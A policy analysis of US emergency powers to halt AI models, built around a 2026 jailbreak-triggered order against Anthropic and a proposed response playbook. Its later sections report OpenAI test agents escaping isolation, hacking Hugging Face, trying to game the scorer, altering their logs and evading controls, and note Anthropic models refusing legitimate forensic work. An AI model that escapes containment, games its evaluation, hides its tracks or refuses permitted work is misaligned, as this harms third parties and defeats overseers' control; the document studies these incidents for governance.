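The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that a series of steps has given the United States a licensing system without a law behind it. Officials now decide which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A company that watched Anthropic's models go offline is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. The think tank imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Although it firmly opposes Trump, it concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and that a president may need a power to restrict models temporarily.

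Some on the right agree with the diagnosis. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice and objects that nobody, apparently including the administration, knows what approval requires. Just Security expected courts to stop any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. But courts can do so only if somebody sues, and a developer that gives in to stay on good terms with the administration won't.

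Other sceptics think a statute would not solve the problem. Adam Thierer of R Street has long warned that licensing advanced models would lead to government control of computing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that this could happen because officials who can block a model's revenue can demand concessions. The first concessions may serve the public, but a later administration could use the same power to restrict speech, as the Chinese government does with its veto over AI products. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, adds that limits on American releases could shift business to Chinese rivals.

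This argument applies most directly to licensing, where every new model gives officials a chance to bargain. Halts should be much rarer, but an official can threaten one at any time. A statute that made the threat more credible might increase the pressure on developers even if nobody ever issued an order. The sceptics have less of an answer for cases where a model is dangerous and its developer disagrees.

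The administration prefers cooperation to regulation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance defended that preference at the accord's unveiling. The case for leaving officials wide discretion is stronger than its critics usually allow. Models change every few months, and a law written to address jailbreaks might be useless against an agent that escapes from a test. If officials published their thresholds, adversaries would learn what the NSA can measure, and developers could keep their models just below them. Some emergencies leave no time for a hearing. Discretion can also favour a developer, as OpenAI's 13-day delay suggests.

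These are good reasons to keep test details classified and to let officials act first and explain afterwards, but not to hide who decides, how long an order lasts or how a company can contest it. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting and "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next serious incident. Officials could then act quickly without having to invent a procedure on the day.

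### Did the order punish Anthropic?

Anthropic was already fighting the administration when Lutnick sent his letter. Transformer reported the suspicion that officials "were not that seriously spooked by the model" and wanted to hurt a company they disliked.

The Pentagon dispute is the strongest evidence for this. A federal judge had concluded that the administration's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, as the Brennan Center recounts. Officials also left GPT-5.5 on sale, although Amazon's technique worked on it too. In explaining the models' return, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). He may have meant the technical term for a model that behaves as intended, but an official could use that wording to justify almost any demand.

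On the other hand, the warning came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. Officials said they had checked the warning with the NSA. They lifted the order after 18 days, though they could have kept it in place while Anthropic prepared for a share sale. Allies of the administration denied any link to the Pentagon dispute. Within two weeks of the order, the White House also restrained OpenAI, with which it was on much better terms.

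The treatment of OpenAI is probably the best evidence that the order to Anthropic was not simply revenge, though it came after critics had already accused officials of bias. Officials sent Anthropic an order with criminal penalties and OpenAI only a request, but they could ask OpenAI to wait because its model had not yet launched. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for Trump, told reporters he couldn't tell whether the June order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", according to Steptoe.

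A third explanation fits the facts at least as well, which is that officials had a real security worry and acted on it more harshly because they distrusted the company. The public record can't show which explanation is right, because Lutnick gave no detailed reasons and had no published standard to meet. A written finding that applied such a standard would have protected both the officials from suspicion and Anthropic from abuse.

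### Would a standing procedure mean more halts?

The main objection to a playbook is that officials will use a power more often once it is easy to use. India's internet shutdowns offer some support for this. They rose from about 30 in 2016 to about 80 in 2017 and roughly 135 in 2018, by the count of the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in. The government issued standing rules for shutdowns in August 2017, but the rise began before the rules could have caused it. Officials also seem to use an easy power often when using it costs people little. The American SEC suspended trading in the shares of 379 companies on a single day in May 2012, and because these were dormant shell companies, investors lost little.

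However, more orders need not mean more disruption. The comparison below measures lost use in days of full halt, counting a day of a narrow block as one fifteenth of a day, the ratio between the two in the earlier invented example. The numbers of orders are also invented.

| What the two sides have agreed | Orders in a year | Lost use, in days of full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 full halt of 18 days | 18 |
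| Whom to call and how to switch off | 3 full halts of 18 days | 54 |
| Also evidence, narrow measures and expiry | 5 narrow blocks of 3 days, 1 full halt of 7 days | 8 |

In the last row, officials issue six times as many orders as in the first, but customers lose less than half as many days of use. A playbook with only contacts and an off switch triples the loss. The fuller playbook also helps only if full halts stay rare. If officials ordered three full halts of seven days each, customers would lose 22 days, more than with no playbook.

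The sceptics could accept this arithmetic and still object, because it leaves out political pressure. An official who can block one function for three days with little effort can use the threat to win concessions on something else. A developer needs protection against such threats even if total disruption falls.

### Which safeguards secrecy defeats

**Published criteria.** This safeguard fails if the criteria are secret, because a developer can't meet or dispute a standard it hasn't seen. The government could publish the kinds of finding that justify a halt order and keep the test questions and scores classified. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger for review, whether a public numerical threshold or a secret capability test, should serve only as a first screen, alongside evaluations of dangerous capabilities, checks for changes after training and incident reports.

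**Equal treatment of rivals.** A developer can't see its rival's file, so it can't check whether officials treated them both alike. An auditor with a security clearance could compare the files and publish how many warnings and orders each developer received. The department's own inspector general might not have enough job security for this role, because Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in his first week back in office. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would be a safer choice.

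**Notice to Congress.** Committees can hear classified evidence in closed session, so this safeguard works better under secrecy than the others do. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending troops into hostilities, and a halt order could carry the same deadline. But members who can't discuss what they heard have few ways to object.

The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override an order. But under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a bill, which the president can veto. A more effective rule would make long halts, perhaps those over 60 days, lapse unless Congress votes to extend them.

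Secrecy weakens court review because a developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, but it doesn't remove this safeguard, since judges can read classified evidence in private. Informal requests weaken it more, because a company that complies voluntarily has no order to challenge. A playbook could require officials to put any request to restrict a model in writing within a day, and a statute could let the developer challenge that document as if it were an order. Some companies would still prefer not to sue a government that buys their products and approves their launches, but reports to Congress and outside audits don't depend on a company's willingness to complain.

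## A full protocol applied to two incidents of 2026

The timetable below combines the steps from the preceding sections into one playbook. It is an illustration, and no government or developer has adopted it. Hour 0 is when someone with evidence of a danger starts treating it as serious. The duty office is the single government office that takes warnings and sends orders. The last column lists the changes each side would probably want, judging by its arguments in June.

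| Step | When | What happens | Is the timing contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | By hour 3 | The developer or an outsider tells the duty office what they saw and whether it is continuing | Yes. Officials would want one hour, developers at least a day |
| Authentication | Ten minutes per call | Whoever takes the call rings back on a number exchanged beforehand | No |
| Joint check | Reproduction by hour 12, comparison with other models by hour 36 | Government testers and the developer's staff run the same tasks | Yes. Officials would want longer to look for dangerous variants, developers a quicker answer |
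| Interim narrow measure | By hour 6, for 48 hours | The developer blocks one function or pauses one test | Yes. Developers would want the check first, officials the option of a full halt |
| Written order | Within two hours of a spoken one | The duty office sends the scope, legal basis, reasons and expiry time | Partly. Officials might want longer if the evidence is classified |
| Full halt, if needed | From hour 36, with 4 to 24 hours' notice | The developer and every host stop the model | Yes. Officials would want no notice, developers several days |
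| Notice to users and allies | Allies before a halt or within the hour, users when it starts | The developer tells customers, and the government calls its allies | Yes. Officials might delay notice to avoid alerting an attacker |
| Review | By hour 48 | A security-cleared outside expert examines the evidence, and the department informs Congress | Yes. Officials would prefer an internal review, developers a judge |
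| Expiry or renewal | A halt lasts 3 days, then up to 14 if testers have reproduced the flaw | Any longer halt needs approval from outside the department | Yes. Officials would want it to last until the repair, developers a firm limit |
| Staged return | About a week | Testers get the model first, then vetted organisations, a small share of the public, and everyone | Yes. Developers would skip stages, officials would leave the dates open |

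If somebody is already using the flaw to do serious harm, the halt comes first and the check follows.

The narrow measure at hour 6 would probably cause the hardest argument. It starts before anyone has reproduced the flaw, so a competitor could use a false report to get part of a developer's product withdrawn. Officials would answer that six hours is already a long time if the report is true. The 48-hour limit reduces the harm from an error in either direction, and the comparison and the outside review both finish before the measure lapses at hour 54.

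The 48-hour limit for informing Congress matches one that Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *AI models are escaping their cages* (2026), attributes to the AI Incident Reporting Act for the most serious incidents. Calling allies early also helps diplomatically. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on foreign talk of a US "kill switch". Diplomats can make that case more easily to a government that heard about a halt beforehand.

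### The June jailbreak, hour by hour

Nobody has published what time Amazon's chief executive raised the jailbreak with the White House on Thursday 11 June, so we assume it was noon and call that hour 0.

By 3 pm the duty office has received Amazon's report and sent it to Anthropic, which already knew about the finding. By 6 pm Anthropic has a narrow measure in place, about 23 hours before Lutnick's letter arrived. The obvious measure is to stop Fable 5 from writing code that exploits a flaw. Its filters would have to refuse such requests instead of passing them to the older model that normally took them, because that model could do the same things.

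By midnight on Thursday the testers know that the technique works. The comparison takes until midnight on Friday and shows that other public models could do the same things, as Anthropic's later retest also found. Meanwhile, Anthropic's security staff can search for signs that anyone else has used the technique, including the China-linked group that officials reportedly suspected. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, and the model was two days old on Thursday, so all the data since the launch should still be available.

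The block lapses at 6 pm on Saturday because there is no sign of serious misuse and the model has no advantage over others. Customers have lost one function for two days, whereas in reality they lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

The officials' spoken demand at 1 pm on Friday falls at hour 25. Under this playbook it would have counted as a request, because it didn't come through the duty office. Lutnick's letter falls at hour 29, with the narrow block in force and the comparison less than seven hours from completion. Officials would have lost little by waiting until midnight, unless they thought the block was failing.

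The result still depends on judgement. The comparison could not rule out a more dangerous result on harder targets, so testers would have to decide how long to look. Anthropic may not have been able to build even a crude block in six hours, because it had never rehearsed one. And an official who thought Mythos-level ability was itself the danger would not have changed his mind on learning that weaker models could pass Amazon's test.

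Such an official could still have ordered a full halt at midnight on Friday. With four hours' notice, the halt would have begun early on Saturday and expired early on Tuesday 16 June. To renew it, the official would have had to explain in writing what Fable 5 could do that its rivals could not. A playbook without the force of law could not have stopped Lutnick from sending his export letter.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

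In early July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test on internal machines meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards off so the results would show the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, says agents in the test got past the isolation and reached the internet on 8 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and data, between 11 and 13 July.

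Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test. It had already found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

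Both companies concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to study the agents' records, disagreed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their conclusion that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers as legitimate. About 700 agents joined the attack, and some altered the records of their actions.

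Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company detected it through AI-assisted monitoring, removed the attacker and told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its internal systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the break-in ended. Its announcement said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true of the activity on OpenAI's systems, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and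 published an account of it.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and rebuilt it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

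Outsiders can check only part of this. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the incident. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had apparently not disclosed a separate episode involving its agents and a German wiki.

### The same timetable in July

Hour 0 is harder to place in this case. The earliest reasonable choice is the evening of 5 July (UTC), when OpenAI's responders opened a security incident. The duty office would have received an alert that night, more than five days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. The narrow measure would have been to pause the cybersecurity tests.

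OpenAI's tests stopped briefly after 5 July, but that didn't prevent the break-in. A 48-hour pause starting at hour 6 would have ended early on 8 July, about two hours after the agents actually reached the internet. A pause would have helped only if the joint check had discovered what the agents were doing. The agents had been passing each other notes about how to get around the controls, and OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance at the time. Government testers working alongside OpenAI's staff might have asked why so many agents were attacking the same service, or they might have accepted the repair, as OpenAI did.

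If OpenAI sent no alert, the next opportunity came when Hugging Face detected the attack, around 13 July. Hugging Face could have called the duty office at once, but it could not have named the developer. The playbook therefore needs a step that was not necessary in June: the office sends the attacker's traces to every frontier developer, only a handful of companies, and asks each to search its systems the same day. OpenAI says the name of one of its servers appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, so a match might have come on 14 July instead of 20 July. The delay mattered because on 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems.

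The timetable fails at the written order. A halt on public products doesn't cover an internal model, and an export letter restricts foreigners' access, which was not the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied either, because its coverage of unreleased models and structured testing is limited.

So the only halt was OpenAI's own. It stopped the test on 20 July and all training and use of the research model by 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. An official with full legal authority to order a halt would have had the same difficulty finding every copy, and the order works only if the developer knows where they are all running. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training.

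### What worked in both cases

| Step | June: possible misuse of a released model | July: agents in an internal test |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | Works, since Amazon knew which model it had tested | Works if OpenAI reports, or if the office can question every developer |
| Authentication | Works | Works, and also proves that a request to search logs is genuine |
| Joint check | Works, but leaves harder targets open | Works only if testers see the agents' records |
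| Narrow measure | Works if a block is ready | Works as a pause, with the developer's consent |
| Written order | Works under export law, though the legal theory is disputed | Fails, since no power clearly applies |
| Notice | Goes to customers and allies | Goes to the companies under attack |
| Review | Works | Works only if reviewers may examine the developer's response |
| Expiry | Protects customers and the developer | Fails if it restarts an unsafe test |
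| Staged return | Works, from vetted users to the public | Works, one kind of test at a time |

The expiry rule fails in July because pausing an internal test takes nothing from the public. When a public model is offline, customers lose out every day, so officials should have to justify each extension. A pause in internal testing does take research time from the developer, and OpenAI said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", but the developer can reasonably bear that loss until it shows that the test environment is secure. For internal tests, the pause should therefore last until government testers or an agreed outside laboratory have confirmed the repair. The developer would be right to ask for a deadline for that confirmation.

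The narrow measure worked within June's timetable, but the July incident revealed a drawback. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work. Hugging Face doesn't say whether the filter Anthropic added after the June order caused the refusals. A cruder emergency block would probably have prevented even more of this work, so the playbook should let approved incident responders keep using the function when it is blocked for everyone else.

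The legal duty to give the first alert also needs to be broader. A California emergency official told legislators on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already judged in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the state laws arguably did not cover it. The only category that might fit requires a model to deceive its developer, and they noted that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had hidden their efforts. METR and Redwood's findings later in August suggest that the agents had. This strengthens the case for a report, but the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is harder to establish.

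Arnold and Llerena want governments to know much more about unreleased models, because developers use their most capable systems internally first, often with fewer safeguards. For many incidents, including ones like this, they would accept slower reporting, with a simple notice at the start and details later. That notice fits the first alert at hour 3. Slower reporting seems less suitable for the July incident now that OpenAI has disclosed that its agents were still breaking into the company's own systems on 19 July.

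Closing the gap in the written order would take a statute or a signed agreement. Congress could extend the halt power to any model that acts on outside systems without permission, whether or not the developer sells it, and limit the testing exclusion to tests that stay contained. Before Congress acts, a developer could agree to pause an internal test when the duty office asks and to keep a current list of where its models run. OpenAI is already building tools to stop tests across the company by type of agent or task.

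Even then, somebody has to notice the problem. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.
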